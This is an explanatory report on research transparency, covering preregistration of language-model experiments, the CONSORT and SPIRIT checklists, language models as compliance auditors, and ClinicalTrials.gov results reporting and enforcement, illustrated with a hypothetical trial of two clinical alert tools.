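Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) simulate economic experiments with language models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. In the passage that Vaccaro quotes, they question preregistering experiments that cost a dollar. They start by contrasting these with traditional experiments, whose high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions.

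One argument for this view is that a skeptical reader can rerun the experiment. In an example from Horton and colleagues, a model judges whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They varied the price and the political outlook they told the model to adopt, then repeated the experiment in ten other languages, with ten alternative scenarios, and with ten more designed to provoke different answers. They provide code for running all of this on almost any model.

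They also regard such simulations as closer to economic theory than to data, and say that findings about people still need to be confirmed with people. Economists don't preregister theoretical models, and there is little reason to preregister a simulation that only suggests what to test next.

Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments take few resources to rerun. She compares these experiments to meta-analyses, which pool published studies. Reanalyzing published studies also takes almost no resources, and researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, because there are so many ways to select and combine the studies. She adds that relying on reruns to find problems leaves that work to reviewers, who have tight deadlines and seldom test alternatives systematically.

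Vaccaro is right about the need to show that the plan came first, at least when readers will rely on the result rather than treat it as a suggestion. But Horton and colleagues have a point that ordinary preregistration is too easy to evade here. Some part of the experiment has to be inaccessible to the researchers until they have fixed the plan.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose registering an analysis before the release of the model it will test. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models, then registers the complete analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible. When a developer releases the first eligible model, the researcher runs the analysis on it and reports the result. The researcher cannot have tuned the prompts to that model without early access to it.

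The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researcher could declare an inconvenient model ineligible and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting thresholds for measures such as price, benchmark score and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a developer launches a new family.

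The test of the protocol used two tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher might want does not exist. In one, the researcher wants to show that AI wrote many scientific peer reviews, and in the other, that people ate less after a diet intervention, though no intervention took place.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available | 100 pairs of consecutive days from users of a calorie-tracking app |
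| The model's task | Decide whether a human or an AI wrote the review | Decide which day had fewer calories |
| True value | 0% by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counts as a manipulated result | At least 3% labeled "AI" | At least 53% labeled as the second day |
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One used a plain prompt, one asked the model to consider evidence for the desired answer, one gave slanted hints, and one described the detection method or the diet as promising. Others added detailed instructions or worked examples, changed the randomness settings, or submitted ten items at once.

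Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 13% of reviews as AI-written when it received ten at a time with the plain prompt. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, labeled none as AI-written, so the protocol would have blocked the false finding. But the same configuration had reached 3% on the two models before Sonnet, so the finding had already carried over from one model to the next twice. The 95% intervals for the two overall rates are wide, at 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

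They also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on March 25, 2026, and six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven configurations had produced manipulated results on the preceding model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. This makes little difference, because there are five failures out of five when starting from the model before it, GPT 5.3 Chat.

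Thomas and colleagues tested two ways a dishonest researcher might choose which configuration to register. One was to pick the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, and the other was to pick the one that had worked on the most models so far. With both strategies, at least 60% of manipulated results failed to carry over. When they limited the eligible models to a single provider, at least 50% failed to carry over, though this figure is based on small numbers.

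Honest researchers seem to lose little by comparison. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries to create a real effect, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model did. The wait for the next eligible release was also short, with a median of 10.3 days and a mean of 14.5 for someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

Waiting for a new model without registering would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a manipulated result under at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search the configurations could have found one.

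The diary results are weaker evidence than they look. About a quarter of all combinations of model and configuration reached the 53% threshold. Of those, 27% reached it again on the next model, so reaching it once barely predicted reaching it again. A model that picked days by tossing a coin would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. A conventional one-sided test would require 59%, as Thomas and colleagues note, and only two combinations reached that. Most of the 44 "manipulated" results could be noise that would disappear with almost any new data.

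The peer reviews are a better test of whether a slanted configuration keeps working. Only about 12% of combinations crossed the 3% threshold there, but 26% of those crossed it again on the next model. Some configurations apparently give misleading results with more than one model, and the protocol won't stop those.

Registering several plans would also weaken the protocol. If each manipulated configuration has a 27% chance of surviving, and the chances are independent, a researcher who secretly registers five has about an 80% chance that at least one will survive. Thomas and colleagues rely on the registries to prevent this.

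Both tasks have only 100 items each and require a choice between two answers. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the protocol would work as well for free-form text or other kinds of analysis. In both tasks the model serves as a measuring instrument, so any competent model should do. In Vaccaro's anchoring simulation the model is itself the subject, so if an effect disappears on the next model, that may reflect a real difference between the two models. Similarly, a hospital can't find out how often one particular AI system misses patients by testing that system's successor.

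## Reporting checklists: how CONSORT works and how well it is followed

A registered or sealed plan is of little use to readers if the report leaves out what they need to compare with it. CONSORT, a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, is meant to prevent such omissions. If the hospital randomly assigned its 2,000 cases to the two alert tools, its study was a randomised trial, and a journal that endorses CONSORT would expect the report to cover every item.

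### What authors must disclose

Some CONSORT items cover routine matters such as the scientific background. Others take specific choices away from the presenter, including most of the choices that Tool B's maker had.

| Item | What the report must contain | What Tool B's maker could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "Where the trial protocol and statistical analysis plan can be accessed" | Keep the plan where nobody can compare it with the report |
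| 10 | "Important changes to the trial after it commenced", with reasons | Replace the primary outcome without mentioning it |
| 14 | Each prespecified outcome, with its measure, metric, method of aggregation and time point | Count misses within 24 hours when the plan said 48 |
| 21b | "Definition of who is included in each analysis" | Leave it unclear whether the denominator is 700 or 1,000 |
| 22 | How many cases in each group were assigned, received the tool and entered the analysis, with losses and exclusions | Omit the 300 declined cases |
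| 26 | Each group's numbers and result for every outcome, the size of the effect and its precision; for yes-or-no outcomes, both absolute and relative effects | Give only "14% lower" |
| 27 | "All harms or unintended events in each group" | Leave out false alarms |

Item 14 has the same four parts as the outcome rows in the hospital's plan, so a reader can compare the two line by line. But according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, two thirds of trials in recent samples from specific fields lacked a complete definition of the primary outcome.

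Item 10 allows changes as long as authors explain them. In one trial that the guide presents as a good example, the investigators had planned to compare deaths from any cause. The trial's monitoring board noticed, in an analysis that did not identify the groups, that deaths were too rare for the trial to give a clear answer. The investigators then added a second primary outcome, death or hospital admission for cardiovascular disease, and reported the change. Readers should be much more suspicious of a change made by someone who has already compared the groups, so authors should also report when each change happened. Audits that compare reports with plans show that many authors do not mention their changes.

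For the hospital's trial, the entry under item 26 would be 20 misses out of 1,000 (2.0%) for Tool A and 21 out of 1,000 (2.1%) for Tool B, with a risk ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.57 to 1.92) and a risk difference of 0.1 percentage points (−1.1 to 1.3). The risk ratio is Tool B's miss rate divided by Tool A's. It matches the "5% more misses" headline, but the entry also includes the interval, which runs from 43% fewer misses to 92% more.

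None of the three headlines about Tool B mentions false alarms, which are the obvious harm of an alert tool because they take nurses away from other patients. Item 27 would require the maker to report false alarms for both tools, and item 15 would require it to explain how it counted them. A tool will seem to have fewer false alarms if they are recorded only when staff remember to complain. The guide strongly discourages authors from setting a threshold for which harms to report, but disclosure still depends on the authors. A reanalysis of patient data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, cited in the guide, found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

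### The flow diagram

CONSORT also includes a diagram that follows participants from enrolment through allocation and follow-up to analysis. The template from Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram*, has a box for each count and space to give reasons wherever participants drop out. For the hospital's trial, the diagram would show 2,000 randomised cases at the top, then split into one branch for each tool. Tool B's branch depends on which analysis its maker chooses.

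| Box | Tool A | Tool B, analysing all assigned cases | Tool B, analysing scored cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated to intervention | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received allocated intervention | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Did not receive allocated intervention | 0 | 300 (no score returned) | 300 (no score returned) |
| Lost to follow-up for primary outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discontinued intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
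| Analysed for primary outcome | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Excluded from analysis | 0 | 0 | 300 (no score returned) |

The 300 declined cases appear in both versions. A maker that prefers the 14% headline can still use 700 as its denominator, but it has to show the exclusion and give the reason. The guide also advises against calling such an analysis "modified intention-to-treat", as authors often do when they have dropped some participants, and recommends defining exactly who is in the analysis.

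The maker could still get around this by arguing that a case "received" Tool B as soon as the software opened the patient's record, and entering 1,000 in every box. If it then counted only the 12 misses on scored cases, the 300 would disappear from the diagram. Item 24a, new in 2025, makes this harder by requiring authors to report how the intervention was actually administered. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of AI interventions, covers the gap more directly. Its 11 extra items, listed in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), include the version of the algorithm, the handling of poor or unavailable input data, and any analysis of the system's errors.

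If the hospital excluded patients with incomplete records before assigning anyone, the comparison between the tools would be fair, but it would apply only to patients with complete records. The diagram has a box for the number of people who did not meet the inclusion criteria, although according to the guide this number is often unavailable.

CONSORT strongly recommends a participant flow diagram but doesn't prescribe its exact form. The guide cites a review of trials in general medical journals, which found that articles with a diagram reported what happened to participants considerably more thoroughly. The diagram may not be the cause, since careful authors may be more likely to include one.

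### The 2025 revision and the link to the plan

In 2025, Hopewell and colleagues revised the 2010 version of CONSORT, which had 25 numbered items. Several of their changes limit a presenter's choices. Authors must now give access to the statistical analysis plan as well as the protocol, which is the full plan for the trial. They must report any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, define who is in each analysis, and explain how they handled missing data. For every outcome, they must also state how many participants in each group had data available. Other new items cover data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest, patient involvement and the assessment of harms. The revision removed the separate item on whether results apply to other settings, which authors now discuss under limitations.

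SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) is the matching checklist for protocols. It dates from 2013, and the current version, published in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), has 34 items. The groups behind the two checklists merged and revised them together, so much of the wording now matches. Investigators define who "will be included in each analysis" under SPIRIT and report who "is included" under CONSORT. The two outcome items list the same four parts. If the hospital followed both checklists, a reader could compare the plan with the report to see whether "all assigned cases" had become "scored cases".

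Chan and colleagues expect comparisons of trial reports with their protocols to reveal selective reporting and undisclosed changes, but they note that this works fully only when protocols are routinely public. Investigators often amend a protocol during a trial, so each version should include a dated record of the changes. Otherwise a reader might compare the report with a protocol that the investigators had revised to match it.

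### What a complete report can still emphasize

CONSORT requires authors to disclose what they did but lets them choose the analysis. Hopewell and colleagues state that it contains no recommendations for designing, conducting or analyzing a trial, and that readers should not use it to grade a trial's quality. Tool B's maker can therefore limit its main analysis to scored cases, report this under item 21b, and still comply fully.

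As with preregistration, the presenter can still choose what to emphasize. Suppose the plan named misses per assigned case as the primary outcome and misses per scored case as a secondary one. The maker could write in its abstract: "Tool B missed 21 of 1,000 patients and Tool A missed 20. Among cases it scored, Tool B's miss rate was 14% lower. Tool B is a promising alternative." All three sentences are defensible, and the full report could satisfy every disclosure item, but a hurried reader would probably think that Tool B did better.

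Researchers call a distorted presentation of a study's results spin. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, spin is common in abstracts, and several studies have found abstracts with claims that contradict the full article or do not appear in it. CONSORT's separate list of items for abstracts includes the primary outcome's result in each group and any important harms. Following that list would stop the maker from leaving out the 21 and the 20, but not from adding the 14%. Item 29 calls for "interpretation consistent with results", but an editor can spot a missing number much more easily than a misleading emphasis.

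The guide also cites some indirect evidence that conclusions can be more favorable than the results. A systematic review of 75 methodological studies, mostly about randomised trials, found that industry-funded studies reached favorable conclusions 34% more often than others (95% interval 19% to 51%). In a separate review of eight analyses, industry-funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by only 5% on average (interval −6% to 15%). The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not an estimate of spin. Industry-funded studies may also reach favorable conclusions more often because companies are better at choosing treatments likely to succeed, or because they pick weaker comparisons.

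Presenters can also find favorable results in subgroups. The guide cites a survey of 72 surgical trials in high-impact journals, 27 of which reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses. Researchers had devised 91% of these analyses after the fact, and only 6% included the test needed to show that the effect differed between subgroups. CONSORT allows unplanned subgroup analyses if authors label them as unplanned.

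Abstracts also omit much of what the CONSORT checklist for abstracts requires. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, cite a study of 463 abstracts from five leading journals that found 67% adherence overall, ranging from 55% to 78% by journal. Surgical abstracts do worse, according to a review of 356 cited in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, where the average rose from 6.1 of 15 items before CONSORT to 8.1 afterwards. The same paper cites a study in which a GPT model wrote new abstracts from full trial reports. Judges found the new abstracts more readable than the originals, but the new ones adhered to CONSORT substantially less. Spin could be harder to notice in an abstract that is easier to read but reports less of what the checklist requires.

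### How well authors follow the checklist

The best-known evidence that CONSORT improves reporting is a 2012 Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues. As Hopewell and colleagues summarize it, the review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not. Articles in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely.

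Hopewell and colleagues accept that this association can't prove that CONSORT caused the improvement. Journals that endorse the checklist may also have more editors or attract more careful authors. Randomised tests of specific aids avoid this problem, because chance decides who gets the help. Researchers tested COBWEB this way, an online tool that guides authors through writing a trial report. Hopewell and colleagues use a format similar to COBWEB's in the expanded version of CONSORT 2025, which breaks each item into bullet points.

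Later audits find steady improvement but large remaining gaps. The largest audit, *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to check 21,041 open-access articles against the 2010 checklist. The share of items reported rose from 27% in 1966–1990, before CONSORT existed, to 34% in the 1990s and 57% in 2010–2024.

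Most of the gaps are in details that would help a reader judge whether to trust the result. Nearly all the articles (96%) gave a scientific background, but only 16% described how the investigators concealed the allocation. Allocation concealment keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which group comes next. Without it, ward staff who wanted Tool B to succeed could hold back a patient with patchy records until the next case was due for Tool A. Only 2.2% of the articles gave the location of the protocol, but the articles span six decades, and for much of that time few authors would have thought to include it.

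Human experts have rated recent trials more favorably. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), ten methodologists rated 150 trials published between 2020 and 2025. Two of them rated each article on 37 sub-items of the 2010 checklist, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Across all articles, they rated 69.7% of sub-items adequate, about 15% inadequate and the rest not applicable. The weak spots were similar, as 62% of articles did not adequately report allocation concealment and 87% did not adequately report who carried out the random assignment.

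Adherence figures in these audits also depend on how inapplicable items are counted. Excluding the inapplicable ratings raises adherence in the same 150 trials from 70% to 82%. Tsybulnik and colleagues instead scored every inapplicable item as unfulfilled, which lowers a trial's score for items under which it had nothing to report.

### Language models as auditors

Checking an article against dozens of items is slow, and human reviewers miss a lot. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite an experiment in which peer reviewers found, on average, three of the nine significant errors that researchers had inserted into trial manuscripts. A language model can check thousands of articles, but it has to detect information that is missing from the text.

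In an encouraging early test in April 2024, Luo and colleagues had six models judge whether reports of 41 trials of AI interventions met the 11 CONSORT-AI items. The best, a version of GPT-4, matched published human ratings 86.5% of the time, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, 61.9%. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard. When the researchers rated the trials themselves, their agreement with the published ratings was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

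Srinivasan and colleagues had four reviewers check the model's decisions on 70 of their articles. The reviewers judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. The model is accurate enough to show broad trends across thousands of trials, but an editor who relied on it to check a single article could easily wrongly accuse its authors of leaving something out.

He and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against their experts' ratings and got much weaker results on omissions. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. Top models scored about 0.88 on adequately reported items, but no model scored above 0.385 on inadequately reported ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts on 80.6% of all ratings, but a checker that marked every item "adequate" would have agreed on 69.7%.

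The models also confused similar concepts, often taking a description of how a computer generated the random sequence as proof that nobody could see it in advance. The test may explain part of this weakness, because the models got no information from figures or tables. So they could not have used a flow diagram, where a reader would look first for Tool B's 300 declined cases.

The choice of model can affect a compliance score as much as the quality of the article does. Tsybulnik and colleagues gave the same 20 immunology trials and the same instructions to three models. The average compliance score was 81% with ChatGPT-4o, 64% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A journal that required 90% would have accepted five of the 20 articles using ChatGPT-4o and none using the other two. Without human ratings, we can't tell which model was most accurate. But an author who could choose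 the model could gain 26 points on average without changing the article, so a journal should name the model and the instructions in advance.

The three models' ratings matched almost completely on whether an article gave its background and objectives. They differed most on the item about why a trial had stopped, and also differed widely on losses and exclusions after randomisation. Trained people have similar trouble with items that need judgment. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two human reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.53 on allocation concealment. The models' agreement with one another across all items ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

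All of these tests used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models may be much better at finding omissions, but they would not resolve a disagreement about what counts as one. When an article mentions no change to its outcomes, Srinivasan and colleagues consider the item not applicable, and they marked their model wrong for calling it unreported. Another team, He and colleagues, consider the silence a reporting failure, and they marked their models wrong for calling similar items not applicable. Srinivasan and colleagues eventually dropped four such items, including changes to outcomes, so their audit of 21,041 articles has no usable figure on whether authors disclosed those changes.

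If an article doesn't mention changes, readers can't tell whether the investigators changed nothing or hid a change. For protocols, Chan and colleagues already say that investigators should state explicitly when an item does not apply and explain why. If the same rule covered reports, Tool B's maker would have to write "we changed no outcomes", which anyone with the plan could check.

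## Mandated results tables

Tool B's maker could satisfy CONSORT by mentioning the 300 declined cases in a sentence deep inside its report. A mandated results table would give it less choice in how to present them. The main example is the ClinicalTrials.gov results database, which requires presenters to show their denominators but still leaves them considerable control over what those denominators are.

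### What goes in the cells

*Results definitions*, the registry's guide to its form, describes four main tables. If the hospital had to report its trial on that form, the tables would look roughly like this.

| Part | Cells the presenter must fill for each group | Tool B's entry | What its maker can still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | Number who started and number who completed | Started: 1,000 | Whether a case without a score "completed" |
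| Baseline | Age, sex, race and ethnicity if collected, and any starting measure used in the primary analysis | Ages and sexes of the 1,000 patients | Average age, standard age bands or custom ones |
| Outcome measures | Title, time frame, number analyzed and result, for every primary and secondary outcome | 21 of 1,000 within 48 hours | The wording of the outcome, and who enters the analysis |
| Adverse events | Number affected and number at risk | Deaths and other medical events on the wards | The threshold for listing non-serious events, and how to name them |

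The participant flow table serves the same purpose as CONSORT's diagram, except that the software automatically subtracts "completed" from "started". The maker must enter the number of cases assigned as "started", but "completed" is looser, like "received" in CONSORT's diagram. Since the hospital followed every patient for 48 hours, the maker could enter 1,000 for both and keep the 300 unscored cases out of this table.

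Patients for whom the tool returned no score should show up in the outcome table. If the number analyzed differs from the number assigned, the presenter has to explain why in up to 500 characters, so a maker that reports 12 of 700 must account for the other 300. The maker could avoid this by rewording the outcome as "patient deteriorated after the tool returned a score but no alert". The hospital can measure that outcome in all 1,000 patients, because those without a score count as "no". The table would then show 12 of 1,000 against 20 of 1,000, with every required cell filled and no missing patients to explain.

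The best protection against this is having to word the outcomes early. When a presenter first creates a results entry, the system copies in the outcomes from the registration, so the presenter must either choose the wording before the trial or change it later and leave a trace in the version history. The presenter also has to give results for every registered primary and secondary outcome, so it can't register 18 and show only the best one. It may add outcomes it thought of afterwards if it labels them "post-hoc".

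Presenters must enter any statistical test that they planned or have made public. If the maker's press release gave a p-value for the scored cases, that test would have to go in the table, but the maker could choose whether to note if the p-value was adjusted for multiple tests. The form has no field for a conclusion, so the maker has nowhere to call Tool B "a promising alternative". The closest field is a 500-character box for the study's limitations.

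### Harms and the 5% threshold

The adverse event tables cover deaths from any cause, serious events (such as a hospital stay, a lasting disability or a threat to life) and all other adverse events. Presenters must count an event whether or not anyone thinks the treatment caused it. Each rate is shown with the number of participants at risk, which can differ from the number assigned if the presenter explains how.

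The presenter must report deaths and serious adverse events however rare they are. For non-serious events, the presenter chooses a frequency threshold of 5% or lower and needs to list only the events that exceed it in at least one group. According to *AdverseEvents Transcript*, from a training session for users of the registry, a sponsor that wants to list every non-serious event can set the threshold at zero.

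The 5% threshold can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a drug trial has 1,000 people in each group, and 48 become dizzy on the drug against 10 on the placebo. Chance would almost never produce a gap that big, but a sponsor using the threshold can leave dizziness out because neither group exceeds 5%. Recording similar complaints under different names can also keep them out of the table. If 30 people in one group report dizziness, another 30 light-headedness and another 30 vertigo, each event stays at 3% and none has to appear, although 9% of the group had much the same complaint. A standard medical vocabulary makes such splitting harder, but presenters don't have to use one.

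Readers can also check the time frame given for an adverse events table. CU Anschutz's *Understanding the "Time Frame" field in the Adverse Events Module* (2021), written for researchers at the University of Colorado's medical campus, defines it as the period over which staff tracked each participant. A study that enrolled people over two years but followed each for eight weeks should enter eight weeks. Its table won't include a harm that typically appears in week 12.

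Event counts also depend on how thoroughly anyone looked for them, so presenters must state whether they assessed events systematically. Readers should check that field for both drugs before comparing their rates.

### The law and how far sponsors obey it

The legal basis in the United States is section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The Department of Health and Human Services later clarified and expanded the requirements in a regulation usually called the final rule, which took effect on January 18, 2017. The rule applies to trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not to the earliest drug trials (phase 1) or to small feasibility studies of devices. Most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside these requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design,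 conduct, and results*.

Results are due within a year of the primary completion date, which is roughly when investigators finish collecting data on the primary outcome. A sponsor can delay reporting if the FDA has not yet approved the product, or if the sponsor is seeking approval for a new use. It can also ask for an extension for good cause, which does not include waiting for a journal to publish the article.

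A sponsor that fails to report first gets a warning, called a pre-notice, and may then get a formal notice of noncompliance. If it doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the formal notice, it faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day, according to slides from the FDA, and possibly prosecution or the loss of grant funding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) puts the current maximum fine at $15,107 a day.

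Many sponsors still don't report results. In an April press release, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the studies highly likely to fall under the law, and past their deadline, had no results in the registry. On March 30 it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering more than 3,000 trials. The denominator of the 29.6% is unclear because, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out, the agency did not disclose which years it had examined. The figure also leaves out sponsors that reported late.

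Results tables may cover trials of harms less completely than trials of benefits. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2026) describes a study of trials that the FDA asked for when approving drugs. Sponsors posted results on the registry for 88.9% of the completed efficacy trials but only 65% of the completed safety trials, though the law may not have applied to some of the safety trials.

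The FDA rarely goes beyond warnings. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count 232 pre-notices of noncompliance since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In mid-2026, the FDA's public list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no fine for any of the eight. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned for tougher enforcement. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines.

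People disagree about why sponsors don't report. In the press release, FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, both lawyers, think that happens in a limited number of cases, and that the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Neither side gives figures that would settle it. Anyone can at least see when a registered trial has no results, which is how the FDA could compile its list of 3,000.

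The European Union similarly requires sponsors to submit a summary of results to its trial database within a year of the end of the trial, whatever the outcome, along with a plain-language version. According to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026), the European Medicines Agency began enforcing disclosure in 2026, moving faster than advocacy groups had expected.

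### The same trial in the registry and in the journal

Investigators often report a trial in both the registry's results tables and a journal article, so researchers can compare the two. *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database and peer-reviewed publications* (Hartung, Zarin and colleagues, 2014) did this for 110 mostly industry-sponsored trials that ended before 2009. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) did the same for 94 large trials that leading journals published in 2016 and 2017.

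| Mismatch between registry and article | Hartung and colleagues | Talebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome described differently | 16 of 110 (15%) | 1 of 94 (1%) |
| Primary outcome has a different result | 22 of 110 (20%) | 19 of 94 (20%) |
| Serious adverse events differ | 38 of 110 (35%) | 24 of 93 (26%) |
| Serious adverse events in formats that can't be compared | Not given | 28 of 93 (30%) |

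Most of the differences in the newer sample were small. Talebi and colleagues also report that 74% of trials had at least one discrepancy, but that figure includes results that the registry and the article gave in different formats, such as an average age in one and age bands in the other. Some mismatches have innocent explanations. The article may have been published before the last data arrived, or the investigators may have refined the analysis without updating the registry.

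Discrepancies in serious adverse events are harder to attribute to carelessness. Hartung and colleagues found 84 trials with such events in the registry. Eleven of the matching articles didn't mention serious events, five said there were none, and 21 gave a different number. In 33 of the 38 trials where the counts disagreed, the registry listed more events. If the mismatches were careless errors, equally likely to go in either direction, the registry would have the higher count in at least 33 of 38 trials only about twice in a million times.

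An article and its registry entry can differ without anyone hiding anything, because the article may count only the adverse events that investigators blamed on the drug, while the registry's definition covers all of them. But an author writing prose can choose the narrower definition or skip the subject without leaving a visible gap, whereas the registry requires a number. Later research suggests that mismatches still occur, though on a smaller scale. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2025), which covered trials that deliberately infect volunteers, found mismatched serious events in only 8.8% of comparisons, but five serious events in the registry were in no published article.

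A trial may have dozens of secondary outcomes, and these match even less often between the registry and the journal article. Hartung and colleagues found that the number of secondary outcomes differed in 80% of trials. In a separate study of 96 trials from leading journals, only 16% of secondary efficacy outcomes appeared in both places with matching results, according to Medical Xpress' *Discrepancies between trial results reported on clinical trial registry and in journals* (2014).

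The registry may itself be wrong, and Hartung and colleagues say it is unclear which source is more accurate. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* compared 137 primary outcomes in the registry with a third source, the FDA's own reviews of the trials behind new drugs. The definitions matched for 95% and the results for 78%, and most of the differences were under 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but the two sources are not fully independent, since the same companies supply the data for both. The reviews contained results for only 19% of the secondary outcomes, so most of those could not be checked this way.

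### A table for patients

Few patients will open a registry entry. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth designed a much shorter table, the drug facts box, which summarizes a drug's benefits and harms on one page. Dartmouth Medicine likens it to the nutrition label on food. The box gives absolute figures, showing how many people out of a given number had each good or bad result with and without the drug.

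In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials in which some people saw drug advertisements with the box and others with the usual fine print. One trial covered two heartburn drugs, and the other covered a statin and the blood thinner Plavix, according to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*. One of the heartburn drugs was clearly better at controlling stomach acid. The Dartmouth's *FDA considers drug fact boxes* (2009) reports that 68% of people who saw the box chose that drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the fine print.

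This effect is very large, and because people were randomly assigned to see the box, it is stronger evidence than most research on reporting formats. It doesn't show that the table format was responsible, because the standard advertisements gave no data on how well the drugs worked, and a plain sentence with the same numbers might have helped nearly as much. The people who designed the box also ran the trials, and choosing between two advertisements is easier than choosing a treatment when ill.

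The FDA's advisory committee on risk communication began considering the box in 2009, and Congress told the government to look into the idea in the 2010 health care law. The agency replied that it needed several more years to decide, and did not make the box compulsory. By 2014, according to WMRA (2014), a public radio station, the designers instead hoped to get the boxes into health systems and electronic medical records, where doctors and patients could read them before choosing a drug. Woloshin also hoped that companies would run better trials once they knew people were looking at the numbers.

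### What the cells cannot hold

Facts boxes would let a reader compare two drugs almost at a glance, because both manufacturers would have to answer the same questions in the same units. The registry's form is more flexible, which makes trials harder to compare. *Second thoughts on the final rule* found that sponsors report even basic baseline facts in so many formats that comparing trials automatically is impractical. It proposes a core set of measures that everyone would have to report in one fixed format.

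A stricter form would help with age, which every trial can report in the same way, but it would help less with anything specific to one kind of treatment. In cancer trials, for example, doctors grade each side effect by severity, which is different from whether it counts as serious, and the registry has no cell for the grade. *The quality of reporting general safety parameters and immune-related adverse events* compared registry entries with published articles for 34 trials of drugs that help the immune system attack tumors. All 34 articles named the severity scale the investigators had used, but only four registry entries did. The registry's form does cover the standard vocabulary for side effects, which was named in all 34 entries but only ten of the articles.

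The hospital would run into this problem with false alarms. The registry defines an adverse event as an unwelcome medical occurrence in a participant and sorts these events by organ system. A false alarm may do nothing to the patient, so it doesn't belong in the adverse event tables. Tool B's maker would have to disclose false alarms under CONSORT. In the registry, it could report them as an outcome, but if it never registered them as one, it could leave them out and still fill every required cell.

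## Checking the report against the plan

A plan, a checklist and a results table restrict Tool B's maker only if somebody compares its report with its plan. The comparison is more tedious than difficult, and researchers who have done it for whole batches of studies keep finding undisclosed differences.

### How to make the comparison

The best-documented example in medicine comes from Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For the hospital's trial, their procedure would go like this:

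1. Find the plan as it stood before the first case. The COMPare team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, then for a later protocol with a log of changes, and only then for a registry entry. If investigators had edited the entry, the team opened its history and used the last version from before the start.
2. List every planned outcome, and treat each time point as a separate one. Misses within 24 hours and misses within 48 hours are two outcomes.
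3. Search the whole report, including appendices, for each planned outcome. The wording doesn't have to match.
4. Classify every difference.
5. Look for disclosure. If the authors admitted changing an outcome, the team counted it as correctly reported and did not judge their reasons.

One researcher went through each trial, a second checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated it.

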